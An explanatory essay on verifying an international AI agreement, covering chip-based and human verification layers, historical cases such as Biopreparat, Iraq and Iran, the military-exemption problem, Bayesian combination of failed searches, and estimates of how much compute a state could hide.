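Suppose a state declares 20,000 chips, split evenly between two military sites. Inspectors could check the serial numbers, install meters and compare the logs with the 175 million chip-hours those chips could provide each year. Few private companies offer that much evidence today. But if the state had another 5,000 chips at a third site and omitted them from the inventory, the site list and the logs, the records would still match. The verifier would have to find those chips through factory records, satellite images or somebody who knew about them.

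### Six layers when the state controls everything

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, once fully developed, check compliance without the other layers. The table gives inferences about how well each would work against a state that controls the site, the staff and the chip supplier.

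| Layer | State controls the site | State controls the staff | State controls the chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Needs inspections for tampering | Little effect | Unreliable unless the verifier can check the design |
| Network taps | Need permission, seals and return visits | Staff may help bypass them | Mostly work |
| Analog sensors | Need permission, seals and return visits | Staff may help bypass them | Mostly work |
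| Whistleblower programmes | Little effect | Much weaker | Need informants at the supplier too |
| Interviews | Host may control who attends | Much weaker | Little effect |
| National intelligence | Works, with difficulty | Harder to recruit sources | Supplier becomes another target |

The chip-based layer relies on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running basic control software that lacks an approved digital signature. The approved software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a key that the owner cannot read. An owner might try to open the chip or disable secure boot, so inspectors would need to examine a random sample of chips for damage.

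A state that controls the designer has an easier method, because it can have every chip built with a secret way around the lock. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning finished chips and comparing them with the published design, but they list this as an unsolved research problem. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced related security features, but Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable. The suspicion would be mutual, since Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust the security features of NVIDIA chips in an American intelligence agency.

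A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so that a trusted computer can check whether the traffic fits the declared work. The verifier would combine readings from analog sensors, such as power meters, with a rerun of some of the declared work, to check whether that work happened and whether it accounts for all the activity measured. Rival states could design and inspect the taps and sensors together, which makes these methods less dependent on an honest chip supplier. The states would still have to stop the host from running an extra cable around the tap or powering some racks from an unmetered supply.

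Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues' list of unfinished work includes suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can trust. They expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. This is reasonable for technical faults, since a flaw in a chip's secure boot need not affect a power meter. It is less true of political obstruction, because a government that refuses to admit inspectors defeats all three hardware layers at once. The three layers based on people need the least new technology, and intelligence agencies may be able to work without the host government's consent, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

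### How many people can keep a secret

The first argument for human sources is the size of the workforce. A leading model needs researchers, programmers and data specialists, as well as technicians to keep thousands of chips running. The technical report on V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists roughly 200 contributors, not counting the people who built the data centre. Any of these people might reveal information because they object to the project or want money, or might simply mention it in conversation.

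Suppose 500 people know enough to recognise a violation, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one comes forward is 39% in the first year and 78% over three years. If only 50 understand what the project is for, the three-year chance drops to 14%.

Secret programmes therefore try to limit how many people understand the work. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, but most did not know they were helping to build atomic bombs. An AI project could divide its work in a similar way. A technician who replaces failed chips doesn't need to know what the chips are training, and a programmer who speeds up the training code might believe it is for a declared model. As AI systems take over more programming, the project may also need fewer people.

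A single well-placed scientist on the Manhattan Project could tell a foreign government more than thousands of construction workers could. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Both sympathised with communism, and Hall had volunteered.

Someone who does pass defence secrets to a foreign government risks life imprisonment or execution in both the United States and China. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the Sunday Times photographs and a description of the site's weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. He could speak to journalists only because he had left Israel, and staff on a secret project may not be allowed to leave their country.

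#### Biopreparat

The strongest evidence against relying on human sources comes from the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its work on germ weapons. Much of that work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that began in the early 1970s and claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

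Western intelligence agencies suspected a violation but did not know how large the programme was. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The West got its first detailed account of Biopreparat in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris.

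If Biopreparat had an average of 15,000 employees over its first 15 years, it produced one such defector per 225,000 person-years. At that rate, an AI project with 500 informed staff would have a 0.7% chance of producing one in three years, compared with 78% under the earlier assumption of 0.1% per person per year. The Soviet rate may be too low for a modern project, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel, many Biopreparat employees probably did not know about the weapons, and nobody had offered them a safe way to report a treaty violation. But nobody has measured the reporting rate for a secret AI programme, and a verifier who assumed 0.1% could be wrong by a factor of more than 200.

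Pasechnik was a valuable source because he directed an institute and could explain how the program's parts fitted together. Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, knew even more. A verifier might therefore do better to cultivate a few senior people than to rely on a hotline for thousands of junior staff.

#### Whistleblowers and interviews

A treaty could make it less risky to report violations. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that countries renouncing nuclear weapons should give their citizens a legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope and private reporting, so that staff can disclose a violation without publishing other secrets.

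Existing protections do not go that far. California's law protects certain employees of AI companies who report serious risks. An American intelligence officer can take a complaint to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to a foreign inspector. Even a state that adopted Rotblat's rule could punish an informant for an unrelated offence, so potential informants might want an offer of asylum for themselves and their families.

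Interviews do not require anyone to volunteer. Inspectors could separately ask ten operators when a cluster last shut down, who used it that week and which racks they had never worked on, then compare the answers with the logs. Operators describing an invented workload may not all remember its many small details the same way. But the host can coach them, and staff with security clearances can legitimately refuse many questions. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, most of the scientists they approached would not speak without a witness or a tape recorder. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

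#### Recruitment patterns and intelligence

Researchers sometimes reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. An analyst looking for a secret AI project could similarly track researchers who stop attending conferences, job advertisements that require security clearance, and graduates who move to a remote city with a new data centre.

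Researchers who stop publishing are a less distinctive sign of a military project in AI than they were in wartime physics, because companies also tell their researchers not to publish. If 2,000 researchers stop publishing every year for ordinary commercial reasons, another 100 who join a military project will barely change the total. The pattern is more useful when it agrees with other evidence.

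An intelligence agency can also recruit an insider, intercept messages or break into computers. Its chances of success depend heavily on the country. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012, destroying a network that had taken years to build. Even a successful agency may be unable to show other states its evidence without exposing the source, which makes intelligence hard to use in an international agreement.

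Sources can also lie. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his claims in its case for the 2003 invasion, but the laboratories did not exist, and he later admitted inventing them. A verifier should treat an informant's account of a hidden AI cluster as a lead and look for the building, chips and power supply it describes.

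### The military-exemption problem

Human sources and satellites can lead a verifier to a military site. Whether inspectors may then go inside is the hardest question in designing an AI agreement, because either answer seems to defeat its purpose. The argument has four premises:

1. The same chips can do permitted military work and forbidden work.
2. If military sites are exempt from inspection, a state can move forbidden work there.
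3. If they are not exempt, inspectors may learn real secrets.
4. States will reject an agreement that exposes such secrets to a rival.

If all four are true, an agreement will either leave a large gap or never come into force.

The same chips can do both kinds of work. Moving forbidden work to an exempt site is harder if it needs a new building large enough for satellites to find, but a base with a few spare megawatts could take 5,000 chips with little construction. A government could also declare an existing commercial data centre a military site, which requires no construction.

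A treaty might limit the gap by exempting only a fixed number of chips, say 2,000 for each country's armed forces. That would allow small classified projects while keeping the total below the several thousand that Baker and colleagues worry about. However, the verifier would still have to confirm that the military had only 2,000 chips, which brings back the problem of access.

Computers at a military base might hold lists of targets, intercepted messages or models that reveal what a country's radars can detect. A rival whose inspectors read these files could learn how to defeat a weapon. If the inspectors only counted servers, the rival would learn roughly how much computing the base has.

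States have sometimes admitted rivals to sensitive military sites. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors carried out more than 300 inspections between 2011 and 2020, including at missile and bomber bases. An inspector could ask to see a particular missile and count the warheads on it, while the host kept each warhead under a cover that hid its design. Inspectors could count AI servers in a similar way. The treaty is a weaker precedent for checking what the servers do, because it never required anyone to look inside a warhead.

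*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI and that a treaty may have to cover even their most sensitive work. One of its proposals is to put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and connect it to a separate data centre that all parties have checked. The separate centre would test the declared computing without showing inspectors the secret data or the results of other work.

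They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in this way today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain difficult to verify even then. The military-exemption problem therefore looks most manageable when counting hardware, harder when checking work in a fixed data centre, and hardest when checking software inside a drone or missile.

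### Managed access in practice

Harack and colleagues propose a technical form of managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to what inspectors are checking. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most ambitious version of managed access. Any of its 193 member states can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The host has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection.

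The host can still protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and limiting chemical tests to checking for banned substances. It can also ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If a data centre had 100 halls, five of them hiding forbidden work, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 68% chance of picking at least one of those five. If all the forbidden work were in one hall, the chance would be only 20%.

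Some of these protections would prevent an effective AI inspection. The convention specifically allows the host to cover computers and log them off, because an inspector looking for nerve gas doesn't need to read them, but an AI inspector would need to examine the computers themselves. Closing even 5% of a site with 100,000 chips would leave 5,000 out of view, which could be too many.

The host also has time to remove evidence before inspectors enter the site. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before they reach the country, and if it disputes the boundary of the inspection it can keep them off the site for another 108 hours, which gives it five days in total. An operator can stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes. Removing the hardware takes longer, because 5,000 H100s fill 625 servers weighing about 80 tonnes. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host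 has to start recording vehicles that leave the site, so a late removal might leave a trace. An AI agreement would need much shorter notice or monitors that were already in place.

No member has demanded a challenge inspection, although several have publicly accused others of keeping chemical weapons. A government that made a demand might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand in return. Supporters can argue that the threat of inspection deters cheating, but the lack of inspections does not show whether it does. For AI, this reluctance is a reason to make visits to military clusters routine, so that asking for one does not amount to an accusation.

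#### Iran and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have used their powers far more often. Their experience in Iran shows that inspections depend heavily on knowing where to go. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the country was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz site turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iran's declared sites for years, but they could not have discovered the plant by checking the accounts of nuclear material at those sites, because it had not yet received any.

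Iran argued that it had not been obliged to declare Natanz. Under the rules it then followed, it had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. A similar rule in an AI agreement would allow a state to finish a data centre before declaring it. Because satellites are good at finding construction, the agreement could instead require a declaration when construction begins, which would make an undeclared building a violation in itself.

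The IAEA already had stronger rules, the Additional Protocol, which it adopted in 1997 after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A state that accepts the protocol must declare more of its nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many places on 24 hours' notice and test for traces of uranium. The protocol allows managed access to protect commercial and security secrets, provided that the IAEA can still reach a credible conclusion. Iran had not accepted the protocol when the opposition group exposed Natanz, so the case does not show that the protocol failed.

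Uranium is also easier to trace than computing. In 2003 Iran delayed tests at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Once an operator has wiped a server's disks and memory, the chips keep no comparable record of what they computed, so AI inspectors would have to collect evidence while the work was running.

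Access to military sites remained slow. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at the Parchin military complex, where it suspected Iran had carried out explosive tests for a nuclear weapon. It did not get in until September 2015, and by then satellite images had shown demolition and earth-moving around the building. The IAEA said these changes had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

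The United States insisted on an exemption of its own, which lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance from its version of the Additional Protocol. This does little damage to the nuclear treaty because the treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that restricted the leading military powers would need to cover the sites that such a clause excludes.

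#### Iraq's missing growth medium

Inspectors have sometimes succeeded by combining records from outside a state's control with access inside the state. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied that it had ever made biological weapons. United Nations inspectors obtained foreign suppliers' records and found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in 1988. Its hospitals needed less than a quarter of a tonne over several years. By the spring of 1995 Iraq still could not account for about 17 tonnes, and that July it admitted that it had made biological agents.

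Here the inspectors applied reconciliation to a secret military programme, and the residual was large enough to discredit the government's story. They had advantages that an AI verifier would probably lack. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the foreign companies that supplied its growth medium had no reason to protect it. The inspectors still did not have the full account, because Iraq admitted to putting the agents into bombs and missile warheads only after Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the country's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

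Iraq also shows why obstruction should not always be treated as proof of guilt. Many governments took its continued evasions as a sign of a serious violation, but American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. A military that refuses to open a computing hall may similarly be hiding a forbidden model or protecting a legal one. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a serious violation when a state refuses to cooperate, but they also offer a more gradual response, in which the verifier asks for clarification, then for a focused investigation, and only later for a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

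#### Inside Biopreparat

After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately pressed Soviet leaders for access to Biopreparat. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four of its sites. The hosts had had months to clean the laboratories and prepare their answers, but the visitors still saw production equipment and test chambers that made little sense for a civilian programme. They left convinced that the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons.

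In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open biological sites to one another. Teams visited non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. The three governments then could not agree on rules for visits to military laboratories, and the visits stopped. Russia's main military biological laboratories stayed closed.

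## Combining the evidence and stating how much is still unexplained

A verifier who has counted chips, studied satellite images and cultivated informants usually ends up with several weak results: a production estimate with a wide margin of error, searches that found nothing, and at least one military building still closed to inspection. An example using a hypothetical state and round numbers shows how to combine such results, and how much the answer depends on whether the searches fail for the same reason.

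### The residual

Suppose the state's chip production implies a stock of 1.0 million H100e, plus or minus 0.2 million. Its declared sites, together with others that the verifier has located, hold 0.85 million, plus or minus 0.05 million. Both margins are 90% ranges. The residual is 0.15 million, and if the two errors are independent its margin is:

√(0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.21 million H100e

The residual therefore lies between about −60,000 and 360,000 H100e. The state cannot have a negative number of hidden chips, so the evidence is consistent with anything from none to about 360,000 H100e, including a secret cluster of 300,000.

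The residual is exactly halfway between zero and 300,000 H100e, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the verifier was equally likely to get this result from an honest state and from one hiding 300,000 H100e. A hidden stock of 150,000 H100e fits best, but it is only about twice as likely as no hidden stock to produce this residual.

Like ChinaTalk's count, this balance can reliably reveal a hidden stock only if the stock is at least about as large as the full width of the balance's 90% range, here about 410,000 H100e. A verifier who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would flag a residual of about 206,000 or more. At that threshold, the verifier would detect a hidden stock of 300,000 about 77% of the time and one of 100,000 about 20% of the time.

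A perfect chip count at the known sites would only shrink the margin of error from 210,000 to 200,000 chips, while halving the production error would shrink it to 110,000. If the residual were still 150,000 after that, both zero and 300,000 would fall outside the margin, and the verifier should look for something in between, such as a smaller cluster or a full warehouse.

The errors may also be related. If the verifier uses the same wrong conversion from domestic chips to H100e on both sides of the sum, part of the error cancels, and the margin could fall to 0.15 million. If the state understates its factory output and exaggerates what its known sites hold, the two errors add up, and the margin could reach 0.25 million.

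Some of the residual probably has an ordinary explanation, such as unrecorded failures, chips in transit or uncatalogued small commercial data centres.

The invented state is an easy case. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled into China is more than three times as wide as the invented state's full range, and smuggled chips are only part of China's total.

### What three unsuccessful searches add

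Suppose that before searching, the verifier put the chance of a hidden 300,000 H100e cluster at 20%, and the residual gives no reason to change that estimate. The verifier then runs three searches, and all of them find nothing. If the cluster exists, satellite analysts would miss it 50% of the time, a check of electricity records 40%, and informants 60%.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance:

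chance of a hidden cluster = p × M ÷ (p × M + 1 − p)

Here p is the starting chance and M is the probability that all three searches would miss a real cluster. The formula assumes that the searches never produce false alarms.

If the searches fail independently, the chance that all three miss a hidden cluster, M, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12. If none of them finds one, the chance that a hidden cluster exists falls from 20% to 0.024 ÷ 0.824, or about 3%.

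Now suppose that any site hidden well enough to escape the electricity check, the best of the three searches, also escapes the satellite analysts and the informants. M is then 0.4, and the chance falls only to 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9%.

| Searches that have found nothing | Chance if they fail independently | Chance if they fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Satellites | 11% | 11% |
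| Satellites and electricity | 5% | 9% |
| Satellites, electricity and informants | 3% | 9% |

In the right-hand column the informants add nothing, because they miss every cluster that the electricity check misses.

The result also depends on the probability the verifier starts with. A verifier who began at 50% would end at 11% if the searches were independent and 29% if they failed together. Two governments with the same evidence could therefore reach different results for as long as they disagreed about the state's character.

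The size of the cluster matters even more. The miss rates above are for a cluster of 300,000 H100e. For a cluster of 5,000, they might be 95%, 90% and 95%. Three fully independent searches that found nothing would then lower the chance that a hidden cluster exists from 20% to only 17%.

Real searches raise false alarms. If satellite analysts would wrongly report a hidden cluster in one honest state out of ten, a positive report would raise the chance that a state has one from 20% to 56%. That is high enough to justify a closer look at the building but too low to justify an accusation.

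### Why a state's searches tend to fail together

A company that wants to hide a cluster has to deceive suppliers and staff whose interests differ from its own, but a state may be able to defeat all three searches through its choice of building.

Suppose a state puts the chips in an old steelworks. Satellite images show the cooling equipment that has always been there, and the state power company's records show the same heavy load as before. The workers have security clearances and live on the site. A verifier would record three searches that found nothing suspicious, although all three results came from the same decision.

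Searches can also fail together because they share leads. Satellite analysts often start from a news report or a tip, and without one they may not look closely at the right image. Koopmanschap and Barten expect combining methods to improve detection when the methods are independent.

A weak search can therefore add more than a strong one if it fails for different reasons from the searches already done. Moving chips into a steelworks does not change how much memory a foreign company sold to the chip factory. Suppose a check of foreign suppliers' records would miss the cluster 70% of the time, however well the state hid the building. If that check also found nothing, adding it to the three that fail together would lower the chance that the cluster exists from 9% to 6.5%. Another satellite search that missed only 40% of clusters would leave the chance at 9% if it missed the same ones as the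 earlier searches.

A government could measure this overlap by testing its analysts on its own secret sites, without telling them where the sites are. If every method missed the same few sites, the government should use a figure closer to 9% than to 3%.

### How much China could hide under Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has estimated how much a real state might hide. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The group recommends this "Plan A" but does not present it as a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group reasons that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. A supplement to the scenario models a covert Chinese project.

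A reader quotes the supplement's main estimate in the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario. The estimate is that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips one year before the deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This 80% range assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

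The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The same discussion gives a median diversion of 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the total, without adjusting for the chance that somebody later discovers the project. In the part of the scenario where China cheats, the project is smaller, at about 500,000 H100e.

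A more widely circulated figure comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is twice the supplement's median and close to the top of its range, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than as a central estimate. An 80% range normally leaves about a 10% chance that the true figure is above the top of that range.

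Alexander then applies the percentage to China alone, writing that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be at monitored sites. But the supplement's percentage is a share of world compute. If China held a tenth of the world total, roughly its share in the counts discussed earlier, 1.4% of world compute would be 14% of China's chips. The United States could then be confident of having located only about 86% of them.

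#### How the model treats detection

In the first stage, when the deal begins, inspectors look for the large data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. The two governments move the chips they find to licensed sites that each side can audit, and auditors at the factories ensure new chips go there too. This requires far more access than outside researchers have now.

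The later stages cover a covert project that escaped detection in the first. It would have to avoid spies and informants for years, and monitoring of legal AI systems would make it hard to use them secretly for research. The group also hopes for new tools, chiefly reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect secret work without revealing it. Its members are very confident that these tools would expose a covert project by 2040. They think detection is likely even without them, but are less sure.

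Correlated failure matters a great deal over such a long period. If a project had an independent 10% chance of discovery each year, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten years. If instead half of all hiding places were never found and the other half had a 20% chance of discovery each year, the chance of discovery in the first year would still be 10%, but the chance of surviving ten years would rise to 55%. This is because the projects that remain hidden are increasingly the ones with good hiding places. The scenario's example of a good hiding place is beneath a hydroelectric dam, which could supply a Chinese project with electricity and cooling water without a new power line.

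#### How long the project would take

*Introducing Plan A* reports that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The estimate assumes that research slows when compute is scarce. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

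Members of the group expect a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship holds at that scale, the project would take about 14 years, with a range of roughly 6 to 22, to make the progress a leading company would have made in one. At six years, a project that started in 2029 would be well ahead of the 2040 date.

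Overall, members of the group estimate about a 10% chance that a covert project would surpass top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

#### Objections to the estimates

Several critics think compute is the wrong thing to count. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a much more efficient way to train AI, which would make even modest hardware dangerous and the decade-long estimate far too high. Another reader replied that around 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, so a small project could make little use of that progress. The plan also restricts research into new algorithms, partly on the assumption that a covert project would learn of any published breakthrough.

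A reader commenting on *Plan A* made a more specific version of this objection. The reader estimated that a human brain does about as much computing as one H100, so 1.5 million H100e could run a great many artificial brains at high speed. The group answered that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, which is why its plan lets legal compute grow while holding back algorithms. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from reinventing a forbidden algorithm. One reply to a similar question was that researchers have long been free to look for brain-like designs but have not found one that works so well, which suggests that finding one is hard.

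A covert project might also avoid doing the research itself by stealing the weights of a legal model or by using distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The group lists both as open problems. Counting hidden chips would not show how far either method had advanced the project.

Other critics think the group exaggerates the danger. One doubts that either government would cheat if both were frightened enough of AI to sign a deal, and thinks espionage would expose a covert project more than 70% of the time. The usual answer is that each country could still gain an advantage by building something slightly more powerful than the deal allows. The same critic suggests that most GPUs fail after about five years. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 54,000 in ten years,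 which would seriously weaken a project that needed more than a decade.

### Reporting the result

A verifier's report should let readers see how much was searched as well as what was found. This is how the invented state's entry might look:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the state have a hidden cluster of 300,000 H100e? |
| What the verifier checked | Chip production, declared and located sites, satellite images, electricity records, informants |
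| What remains unchecked | One military computing hall, which the state refused to open |
| Smallest hidden cluster the verifier would have noticed | About 410,000 H100e from the chip count, with 95% probability. The searches had an 88% chance of finding 300,000 if they fail independently, or 60% if they fail together |
| Residual | 150,000 H100e; 90% range −60,000 to 360,000 |
| Chance of the cluster | 3% to 9%, starting from 20% |
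| Evidence that would raise the chance | Factory logs showing higher production; an unexplained site with enough power; a credible informant |
| Evidence that would lower it | Factory logs showing production near 0.85 million; records of scrapped chips that inspectors can confirm; a visit to the closed hall |

The entry on the smallest noticeable cluster should give the cluster's size and the probability of detecting it. Without both, even a verifier who had not looked could truthfully report "we found no hidden cluster." The report should also keep the 3% to 9% range, because a single figure would hide the disagreement about whether the searches fail together.

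#### Reading missing evidence as compliance

The simplest mistake is to count a search that never took place as one that found nothing. Suppose the power company refuses to hand over its records, and the verifier marks that check as clean. Assuming independent searches, the report would then give a 3% chance of a hidden cluster. The correct figure, based only on the satellite and informant results, is 7%.

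A small residual can also be misleading. If the verifier publishes its production estimate of 1.0 million H100e, the state knows what total its declaration has to reach. It could eliminate the residual by declaring 150,000 H100e as burnt out. The verifier should count those chips as explained only after inspecting the broken hardware or finding other evidence that it exists.

#### Reading missing evidence as guilt

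A newspaper could truthfully report that 150,000 H100e were "unaccounted for" in the invented state. Many readers would take this to mean the state had hidden them, although the same evidence fits an honest state whose production the verifier overestimated.

Refusing an inspection is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheating states refuse more often than honest ones. Suppose a cheating state would keep the military hall closed 90% of the time, and an honest state with real military secrets would do so 60% of the time. A refusal would then raise the chance of a hidden cluster from 9% to 13%. If honest states refused only 5% of the time, as they might for an ordinary commercial site, a refusal would raise it to 64%. An agreement that made visits routine would make a refusal more informative, because honest states would have less reason to refuse.

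The harm from a false accusation depends on what governments do next. Some strategists favour deterrence by sabotage, in which rival powers watch each other's AI projects and threaten to disable any that go too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that chips, compute and data centres are probably not enough on their own to predict a rival's progress. Even if the verifier found all 300,000 H100e, it would still have to learn what they were running before anyone could judge how close the state was to a dangerous system.
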